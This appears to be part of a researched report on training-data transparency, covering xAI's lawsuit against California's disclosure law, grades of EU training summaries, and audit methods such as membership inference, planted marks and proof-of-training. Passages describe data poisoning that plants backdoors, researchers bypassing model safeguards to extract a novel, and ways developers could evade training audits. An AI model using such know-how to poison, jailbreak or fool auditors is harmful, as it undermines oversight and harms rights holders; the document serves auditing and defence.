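Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it for xAI while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

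### The arguments for secrecy

xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague, compels it to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

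The argument about rivals has some merit, because the Olmo 3 team had to train many tiny models to find a good mixture of sources, and a competitor could avoid that expense by reading the mixture in a public document. However, the EU form expressly does not require the mixture, and California says its law requires only general descriptions. The state's lawyers add that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The lawyers may have trouble saying how far the law goes, though. At the hearing, one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

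CAIDP, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a fair complaint about ownership, but it does not fully answer xAI, because a selection can be valuable and secret even when each item in it belongs to someone else. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more broadly in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

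Developers could also object to disclosure on security grounds, although xAI's reported arguments do not include this one. If 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a list of the sites a crawler relies on would help an attacker decide where to put them. This is an inference from the poisoning experiments. The objection is weak for the largest websites, which an attacker could guess, but stronger for a complete list of small, trusted sources. A developer could still give that list to an auditor in confidence.

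### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin assessed Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain the lab's method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). They turned the EU form into 242 questions, such as whether the developer has given its name and whether the links work. An assessor scores each answer as 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance.

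The questions cover six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. Optional fields also count, to reward developers who volunteer more information. A second person then went through each assessment with the original assessor, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weaker evidence of reliability than the clinical studies in which two reviewers judged the same records independently.

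As of 12 January 2026, the team had found only five summaries, and none was from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Those for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bria 3.2 and the Polish model Bielik also scored fairly well. The fifth, a Microsoft document about Phi-4 that resembled the form but did not have its title, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

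The number has since grown considerably. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64. These grades show the range:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
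| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a grade above C+. Small developers received most of the best grades, which shows that cost does not prevent a good summary.

The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary, but it could not find one for any of them. Google made 14 of these models, and the list also includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist, since developers publish them in many different places. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

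The grades measure transparency and usefulness, not truth. Some questions concern accuracy, including whether the stated number of tokens is correct, but the assessors worked from published documents and had no access to the training data. They could notice a contradiction between two documents, but not a false figure that a developer repeated consistently.

Bria's assessment shows that a high score can be poor evidence that a summary is true. Bria's summary describes a model trained only on licensed data, and it scored 100% for the section on crawled data. If a developer says it did not crawl the web, the section's remaining questions do not apply, so a developer that had secretly done so could get the same score by answering "no". There is no sign that Bria did this, but the score is not evidence that it didn't. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's D+ for usefulness is not evidence that anything in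 OpenAI's summary is false.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned cybersecurity and other safety measures. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

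A company that ignores such a request can expect a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on summaries is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission expects developers to fill in the form accurately, and the AI Office may verify that they have. But under the explanatory notice, the AI Office will not assess works one by one or check whether a developer used specific content. This makes it much more likely to notice a missing answer than a false one. An author who suspects that a developer trained on a particular novel must therefore go to court or use mediation.

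Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help with false answers. A developer's engineers know which files they loaded, so they could recognise a false summary without any statistical method.

### Which false statements an outsider could detect

Outsiders can test a statement only if somebody other than the developer has a record of the same events. For most of the form, nobody does. The following assessment is an inference from the form's contents:

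| False statement | Who might notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not crawl the web | Website owners | Visits from its crawler in their server logs |
| The crawler obeyed opt-outs | Website owners | Visits to pages that they had closed to it |
| Another company's model generated the synthetic data | That company | Its usage records |
| The developer did not train on users' conversations | Staff | Internal records |
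| The list of datasets is complete, when it omits a pirate library | Staff, or the other side in a lawsuit | Download records |
| The corpus is in the middle size range, when it is larger | Staff | Training records |

Even a crawler's visit recorded in a server log does not prove that the page entered a training corpus, because companies also use crawlers to build search indexes or answer users' questions. A crawler can also hide its name.

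The summaries would therefore rarely let an outsider detect a false statement, and would be least useful for the most disputed statements. They still have some value as evidence, because a developer that signs a specific, dated statement can get into trouble if a lawsuit or leak later contradicts it. A vague statement carries much less risk, since "publicly available internet data" could describe almost anything, including pirated books that anyone can download.

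Orr doubts that more detail about the contents would be enough. He argues that developers should explain how and why they chose their data, since people who know only what is in a dataset have little basis for contesting those choices. For example, he says nobody outside the companies knows what determines which pages their crawlers collect first. This is a good argument if the aim is to challenge a developer's judgement, but figures are more useful than reasons for detecting false statements. Nobody can disprove a developer's account of its motives, but a publisher can check a reported number of page visits against its own logs.

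### Figures that would make a summary checkable

Clinical data providers also withhold the underlying records, but the best of them publish figures that readers can use. NHS England, for example, publishes counts of matches at each step of its linkage. The GUILD guidance also asks for error rates, but it is voluntary, and clinical practice often falls short of it. The EU form requires neither an exact count of documents or tokens nor any error rate. AI developers therefore now have a stricter legal duty to report than most people who link patient records, but the facts they must report are less informative.

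These additions to the form are an inference from the clinical methods:

| Figure | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Tokens from each type of source, before and after filtering | Anyone could check that the parts add up, and compare them with the developer's other documents |
| Documents taken from each Common Crawl snapshot, and how many remained after each filter | Researchers could run the same filters on the same snapshot |
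| Pages the crawler fetched from each domain, by month | The domain's owner, using server logs |
| Pages from each domain in the final corpus | An auditor with access to the corpus |
| Documents from each licensed supplier, reported privately to the AI Office | The AI Office, by asking the supplier |
| Synthetic tokens from each outside model, by month | The company that runs the model |
| Share of opted-out pages that the filter missed in a random sample | An auditor, by drawing another sample |

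Developers need to report the number of pages they fetched separately from the number they used. Suppose a newspaper's logs show 40,000 visits from a developer's training crawler, and the developer reports that it used none of the pages. The newspaper can't tell from its logs whether that is false, because the developer might have filtered out every page. If the developer must also report how many pages it fetched, the newspaper can check that figure exactly against its logs, and an auditor can look for the pages in the corpus.

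Developers could show each domain's counts only to its owner, through a website where owners first prove that they control the domain, rather than publish them all. Rivals would learn almost nothing, which would answer much of xAI's objection. If a developer gave false counts for 1% of domains and 300 owners chosen at random checked theirs, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would find a discrepancy. A developer that lied only about one newspaper would escape a random check, but that newspaper would have the strongest reason to check its own figures.

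These figures would not reveal a pirate library that the developer had left out of every count, because the remaining totals could still add up and no publisher's server would have recorded a visit.

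## Testing a finished model for traces of its training data

An outsider who cannot see the corpus or the developer's records may still be able to query the model and judge whether it trained on a given text. This is called membership inference, and it began as privacy research. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) on several datasets, including hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

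Copyright owners and auditors now want to use such tests as evidence. A good test can support the claim that a developer used a particular text or dataset, and sometimes the claim that it did not. No test can produce an inventory of the corpus, because the auditor has to choose and supply each text to be tested.

### From loss scores to likelihood ratios

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the text, so a text it predicts well has a low loss. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the corpus. The simplest test therefore calculates the loss on a disputed text and flags it as possible training data if the loss is below a threshold.

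Loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence may have a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy, and a strange poem may have a high loss even if it did. Min-K%, a common refinement, averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens, such as unusual names, which a model is unlikely to predict well unless it has seen them in that context.

A stronger method compares the model with reference models that did or did not train on the text:

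1. Take a large pool of texts and train many reference models, each on a random half of it.
2. Collect the losses on the disputed text, separating the reference models that trained on it from those that did not.
3. Calculate the loss of the model under test, and how probable that loss would be in each group.
4. Divide the first probability by the second.

The result is a likelihood ratio, as in Fellegi–Sunter linkage:

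likelihood ratio = probability of this loss if the model trained on the text ÷ probability of this loss if it did not

In an invented example, reference models that trained on a text have an average loss of 2.9 on it, and the others average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The model under test has a loss of 2.85. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, compared with about 24,000 for agreement on a birth date in the earlier linkage example.

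Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this method on a large scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used 128 reference models for each test. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member (a text in the training data) scores higher than a random non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

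When the models saw each text only once and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose to 0.753 with a single pass over a smaller dataset, and to 0.797 with ten passes over the standard amount of data. Because repeated texts are easier to detect, thorough deduplication presumably hinders detection.

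Changing the random order of the training data could also change whether an individual text was classified as a member. Half of the texts in the pool were members, yet the 1,000 texts with the highest scores included 287 non-members.

Nobody outside a frontier developer could train 128 comparable models, so auditors would have to use weaker tests. Most of these still need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities from the text a model generates, and calls this kind of test underexplored.

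### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose a test flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. An auditor uses it on 10,000 texts:

| | If the developer used one text in 10 | If it used one text in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 100 |
| Members flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Non-members flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 17% |

The test is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, most of the items it flags as training data were not in the training set. Similarly, when a hospital links two large files, most of the matches can be false.

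On the Fellegi–Sunter scale, a positive result adds 4.3 points in favour of membership (log2 of 20), while a negative result subtracts only 0.3 (log2 of 0.80 ÷ 0.99). If a text had a 10% chance of being in the training data before the test, a negative result lowers that chance to about 8%. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that the developer left the text out.

Patient-matching software can estimate from the records what share are true matches, but an auditor may have little idea what share of a publisher's articles a developer used. The auditor could report the positive predictive value for several plausible shares, as in the table.

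### The missing negative control

The calculation also assumes that the false-alarm rate is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that this rate usually can't be known for a finished production model. To find it, an auditor would have to know how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without the disputed text, and outsiders have neither the corpus nor the money to retrain the model.

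Researchers tried to avoid retraining models by using recent texts as negative controls. Some compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which they treated as part of the training data, with articles from 2023 or later, which were too recent to be in it. The newer articles covered events such as the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023. An older model would predict these articles poorly even if it had never trained on the pre-2017 ones.

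Hayes and colleagues report that tests of whether a text was in a model's training data had achieved AUCs of around 0.8. When other researchers drew the training and non-training texts from the same source and period, the tests often did barely better than guessing, because the high scores had mostly come from differences in date and style between the two groups.

A more careful approach compares texts published just before and just after a model's training cutoff. This removes most of the difference in date, but Zhang and colleagues note that developers may collect different sources at different times. If a developer last copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, none of the newspaper's articles from the final month are in the training data. The test would then find no evidence of training on the newspaper, even if the developer had used every article published before that copy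 was made.

Authors could instead compare how well a model predicts a published work and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail too, by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia all mention him. Similarly, a model's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that its developer trained it on the book.

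Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that are not in the training data but closely resemble items that are. A developer accused in court could demonstrate this to discredit the auditor. With text, a test might flag one edition of a book when the developer had used another. The difference may matter little to the author, but it matters a great deal if the developer had a licence for only one edition.

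These objections are strongest against tests of ordinary texts chosen after training, and weaker if the auditor has exchangeable controls, meaning non-members that would be statistically interchangeable with the disputed texts if the developer had used neither. Articles that a publisher had withheld at random might qualify, provided the published ones had not influenced other websites. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to control for confounding differences between members and non-members.

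### Testing a whole book or dataset

Weak evidence from many texts can be combined to test whether a model was trained on a dataset. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines several membership scores for each text, then compares the suspect dataset with a matched set of non-members. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for services that return only text. The test briefly fine-tunes the model and compares its outputs for suspect texts and known non-members.

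A more complete method appeared in November 2026. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, test individual documents as follows:

1. Split each document into passages and calculate several membership scores for each passage.
2. Combine the scores, using weights learned from documents known to be members or non-members.
3. Combine the passages into one score for the document, in a way that lets a few strong passages dominate. A plain average could hide them.
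4. Compare the document's score with those of known non-members to get a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the developer had not used the document.

If none of 99 non-members scores as high as the document, its p-value is 1 in 100. The combined score for a passage approximates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, plus a constant, so it resembles a Fellegi–Sunter weight. Adding the weights would require the passages to be independent, which is unrealistic for passages from one book. The final step avoids this assumption because it compares whole documents with each other.

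The method can also test a collection by comparing its pattern of scores with that of non-members. A third procedure lists suspicious documents while limiting the expected share that are wrongly listed. Niu and colleagues set this limit at 10%. The procedure requires stronger evidence when fewer documents look suspicious. In a collection of 100, a single document would need a p-value of 0.001 or less to be listed, but ten documents would all be listed if each had a p-value of 0.01 or less.

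Niu and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of text. They used one of these, books, only to test individual documents. The table shows results for the other three, and its last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 texts, half of them members:

| Text and model | Members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Collections detected | Members on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in the original training of Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
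| Synthetic articles used to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers used to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

For the scientific papers, the test almost always detected that a collection of 100 contained members, but it could identify fewer than a tenth of them. If one paper in 100 were a member, a paper flagged at the 1% false-alarm rate would have about a 14% chance of being one. A publisher might therefore have good evidence that a developer used its archive but be unable to tell which articles were used.

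The fine-tuned models had seen the synthetic articles ten times and the medical records twice, which may explain why the overall AUC was higher for those texts than for the papers. Frontier models are much larger, and these results don't establish how well the method would work on them.

The guarantees hold only if the controls are exchangeable with the non-members among the disputed texts. In one check on the medical records, Niu and colleagues changed only the mix of answer lengths among the controls. When a tenth of the collection were members, including too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above the 10% limit. The researchers suggest that texts published after a model's release could serve as non-members, but this would bring back the problem of dates unless the auditor could correct for it.

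The method worked best on the medical records, which came from the online clinic HealthCareMagic, but nobody had tried to disguise them. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same clinic to simulate a dishonest developer. The developer trained on only part of the data, paraphrased it, or trained one model on it and then used that model to train another. A standard membership test failed in all three cases. It rated the clinic's data as less likely to have been in the training set than synthetic conversations from ChatGPT, probably because the synthetic text was simpler and easier to predict.

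Huang and colleagues propose comparing the vocabulary and meaning of a model's output with those of the owner's dataset. For example, models trained on the clinic's data still used words such as "ChatDoctor" and "query" unusually often after the attempts at disguise. The comparison might reveal use of a dataset that other tests miss, but another dataset with the same style could presumably leave similar traces.

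### Evidence that a developer did not use a dataset

A developer accused of using a dataset may want to prove that it did not. The weak tests described above can't prove this, because they would often miss a dataset the developer had used. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a test in which a positive result is evidence of non-use.

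PRISM relies on the fact that models usually agree about which documents are hard to predict. Training on the documents disturbs this ranking, because the hardest ones become much easier. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, for example because it is older than the data.
2. Make a copy of the reference model, and train the copy on the dataset while also teaching it to imitate the model under test.
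3. Use all three models to rank the documents by difficulty.
4. See whether the ranking from the model under test is closer to that of the original reference model or to that of the copy.

A ranking significantly closer to the original is evidence that the model under test did not train on the dataset. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets, including scientific papers, emails and Reddit posts. It correctly ruled out training on any of them for four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters (all p-values were 0.0002 or lower). The researchers also trained the smallest model further on part of each dataset. PRISM did not wrongly rule out training on any of those parts. It correctly ruled out training on the held-out parts of seven datasets, but the result for the eighth was inconclusive.

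The test's results depended heavily on the choice of reference model. The main results for the retrained model used a reference with 1 billion parameters. When Shetty and colleagues substituted references with 70 million or 160 million parameters, the p-values for three of the four datasets they tried fell below 0.05, so the test would have cleared the model of using data it had trained on. An auditor should therefore choose the reference model before seeing any results, and should not let the developer choose it.

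PRISM also assumes that a developer used all of a dataset or none of it. It would be hard to use PRISM to check Anthropic's statement that none of its commercial models trained on the two pirate libraries in the *Bartz* case. Many of those books are old and widely copied, so it would be difficult to find a capable reference model that had not been trained on them, and a developer could have used only some of them. The test is better suited to a new, clearly defined dataset, such as a hospital's records that a company had promised not to use for training.

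### Planted and marked texts

An owner who prepares before publication can create a much better negative control. Zhang and colleagues describe how a news site could generate a set of random strings, publish one in its articles, perhaps hidden in a page's code, and keep the rest secret. After a developer releases a model, the site ranks all the strings by the model's loss on each.

Suppose there are 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the published one, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. It has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of being in the top ten. In general:

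false-alarm rate ≤ number of top places that count as a detection ÷ number of strings

This holds for any model and any corpus, as long as the owner chose the string at random and its publication did not influence other training data. Few people would copy or discuss a meaningless hidden string, so using one avoids the Harry Potter problem.

The unpublished strings serve the same purpose as the synthetic decoys in record linkage. Robach and colleagues had to assume that their invented people resembled the real people who had no match, but here choosing which string to publish at random guarantees that the unpublished strings are comparable with the published one. However, a planted string must be online before the developer collects its data, whereas analysts can add decoys to an existing patient file at any time.

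In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) use marks made of invisible characters, so readers see the author's text unchanged. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. A trusted organisation issues the marks and records which one the owner chose, so that the owner can't pick a more convenient one later. The auditor gives the model a passage containing the cue and checks whether it generates the reply, then repeats the process with the unused marks. The test doesn't require token probabilities.

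The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 documents at a time. With only a few marked documents, the models almost never gave the reply. On a set of blog posts, the rate rose sharply at about 40 marked documents for one model and 60 for the other, and levelled off at about 75% for both. On other texts, the rate reached as much as 98%. Unused marks caused no false detections in the experiments.

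The marks survived six standard cleaning procedures, including FineWeb's, but Li and colleagues designed them to withstand ordinary processing, not deliberate removal. Software that deletes invisible characters would probably remove them. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where 40 marked documents made up 4% of the data. The test may not detect an author's 40 essays in a corpus of billions of documents.

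Watermarks in the wording should be harder to remove. A program divides the vocabulary at random into two lists and slightly favours words from one list as it writes or rewrites a text. Models trained on enough of this text tend to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method suits synthetic text well, but novelists are unlikely to let software change their wording.

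With either kind of mark, a missing signal is weak evidence, because the developer may have filtered out the page or the model may not have memorized it. An auditor with the developer's cooperation could plant marks in the corpus before training and measure how often they leave no signal.

### Getting a model to reproduce a book

If a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage that the auditor has not supplied, coincidence is not a realistic explanation. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models, since superseded, could do this in August and September 2025. The researchers first got around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, then gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. The other two models complied without their safeguards being bypassed. The researchers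 counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

They recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. These results are strong evidence, more convincing than any loss score could be, that all four models were trained on text from the novel.

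Ahmed and colleagues' negative control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue it. One control can't establish a precise false-alarm rate, but a precise rate matters less when the matching passages are so long.

Failure to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the book was not in its training data. None of the models could continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that was in the Books3 collection, and most attempts on the other copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, so it may have memorized more than it produced. In a separate experiment, Hayes and colleagues looked at the texts their membership test had correctly identified as training data with the most confidence. Even the easiest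 of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Extraction also doesn't show where the developer got the text. A model could have learned a famous passage from a pirated book, a purchased copy or hundreds of websites that quote it. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims to the passages they recovered, except where they recovered almost a whole book. To prove that a developer had trained on a particular pirate library, an auditor would need the developer's records or extracted text containing an error found only in that library's copies.

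### Tracing one model to another

A developer may also misstate which model it started from, for example by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model and claiming to have trained its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing are still visible.

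Language models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than earlier ones. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of the original model's training texts, then checks whether it does better on the texts that the original model saw later. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independently trained model should show no such pattern. The random order provides a reliable negative control, much as the random choice of a planted string does.

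The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. For three of the models with the weakest results, the retraining that hid their origin had also made them much worse at predicting text than the originals.

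The test requires a record of the order in which the original model saw its data. A developer that wants to keep its corpus secret could release the order for only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. Running the same test on two models could also help an auditor find out whether they share a base model, which was the condition for hidden traits to spread in the owl experiment. This last use is an inference.

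The test also found an apparent error in the documentation for the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped, which describes the training data as a deduplicated version of the Pile, a public corpus. The model's predictions instead followed the training order of the version that still contained duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had often used this model to study how training works, and some may have relied on the wrong description of its data.

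## Proving that a stated corpus produced a given model

An auditor can trace every document in a corpus to its source and still not know whether the developer trained on that corpus. The developer could prepare a clean corpus for the audit and train on another. Membership inference might expose the switch, but it often misses text used in training, so better evidence has to come from the training run.

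Drug companies could cheat in a similar way, by changing a trial's results after learning which patients received the drug. Trial software therefore keeps an audit trail of every entry and correction, with the time, the person responsible and the old value. Once the data are complete, the company locks the database so that nobody can edit it, and only then finds out who received which treatment. Research databases such as MIMIC-IV have numbered versions so that, if a study names the version it used, others can rerun the analysis on the same data.

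These controls work only if the record keeper runs them honestly. Someone with full control of the system could set back its clock or rewrite the log, and a locked database can still contain invented patients. In drug trials, outsiders reduce this risk because hospitals keep the original charts and the regulator's statisticians can rerun the analysis. Rerunning a frontier model's training would cost about as much as the original run, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks.

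### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the problem proof-of-training-data. In their scheme, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training run. It contains the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

A transcript alone would be easy to fake. A developer could, for instance, claim that the model happened to start with its final weights. The scheme prevents this by tying the start of training to the data:

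1. **Fix the start and the order.** The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. **Train.** The developer saves checkpoints along the way.
3. **Hand over the transcript.**
4. **Check the seed.** The auditor recalculates it from the data and confirms that the starting weights and the order match.
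5. **Test the model's memory.** For each segment between two checkpoints, the auditor checks whether the model has just become better at predicting the documents it supposedly trained on.
6. **Rerun some segments.** The auditor repeats the training for any suspicious segment and a few random ones, then compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

Changing one character in one document produces a different seed, and so a completely different training order. This makes it very hard to swap in a cleaner corpus after training and find an order that fits the existing checkpoints.

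The memory test works because language models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as follows:

memorization of a document = average loss on held-out documents − loss on that document

The figure jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then slowly fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint, there is no jump. The seed also determines which documents are held out, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones.

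The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. The same memory effect appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger models. Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training. Each of the 18 segments that the auditor reruns adds roughly 5.6%.

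### What the transcript misses

Choi and colleagues considered several ways to cheat:

| Deception | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|
| Choosing convenient starting weights, or designing data to steer the model towards particular weights | The seed |
| Joining two training runs to hide the data used early in the second | An abrupt change in the weights, and no memory of documents from before the join |
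| Inventing checkpoints in between to smooth out that change | No memory of the documents supposedly just used |
| Skipping some of the declared documents | Weaker memory of that segment's documents, even when only 5% are missing |
| Adding undeclared documents | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by rerunning the segment |

Adding undeclared documents is the hardest deception to detect because the auditor does not know which documents to check with the memory test. In the experiments, the researchers increased the data in one segment by 50% with similar web text, or by 5% with computer code. Both additions changed the weights enough to look suspicious.

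A modest addition of data to a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are among the main reasons for auditing a corpus. Even rerunning a segment that contains added data might not reveal it, because the comparison has to allow for small differences in results between computers, and a single book might change the weights by less than that allowance.

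The scheme also requires the developer to show the auditor its data, code and weights. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of the data during training, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

### Replaying training exactly

If an auditor could reproduce every training step to the last bit, the audit would not have to allow for small discrepancies that could conceal training on an undisclosed book. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to do this across different types of graphics processor (GPU).

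The software calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result after each layer of the network, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. But occasionally two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore logs its rounding decisions near these boundaries, and the auditor rounds the same way.

Both sides also keep hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through training, then from halfway through the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons would locate the first disagreement. A judge could then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who was right.

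Srivastava and colleagues' method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, and the team left training across many machines for future work.

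*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run without repeating all of it. The software records each training step as it happens, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to hide extra training between steps. The software also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result.

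The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Outsiders can check whether the record contains a particular text without rerunning anything. The search relies on hashes, so it would presumably miss a paraphrase.

Liu and Sharma report detecting added data much more reliably than an earlier method by Choi and colleagues, and with near certainty at the amounts known to plant backdoors. But they spread the additions evenly over the run. Random checking is much weaker if a developer concentrates them:

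| Steps that used undeclared data | Chance of repeating at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If 250 malicious documents were in 250 different steps, the check would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If they were all in one step, the chance would be 1%, although later training might remove a backdoor introduced in a single step.

The checking software also runs on the developer's own machines. The fast version relies on a disguised program that the developer is assumed to be unable to forge, copy or modify. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It may be good enough for the research leaderboard they built, but a frontier developer would have far more skill and motivation to break the program.

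### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its input data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that, when applied to training, such proofs usually show that someone started with certain data and a random seed and followed the training procedure to reach the final model. An auditor would not need to see the corpus or the weights, which would answer many of the developers' objections to audits.

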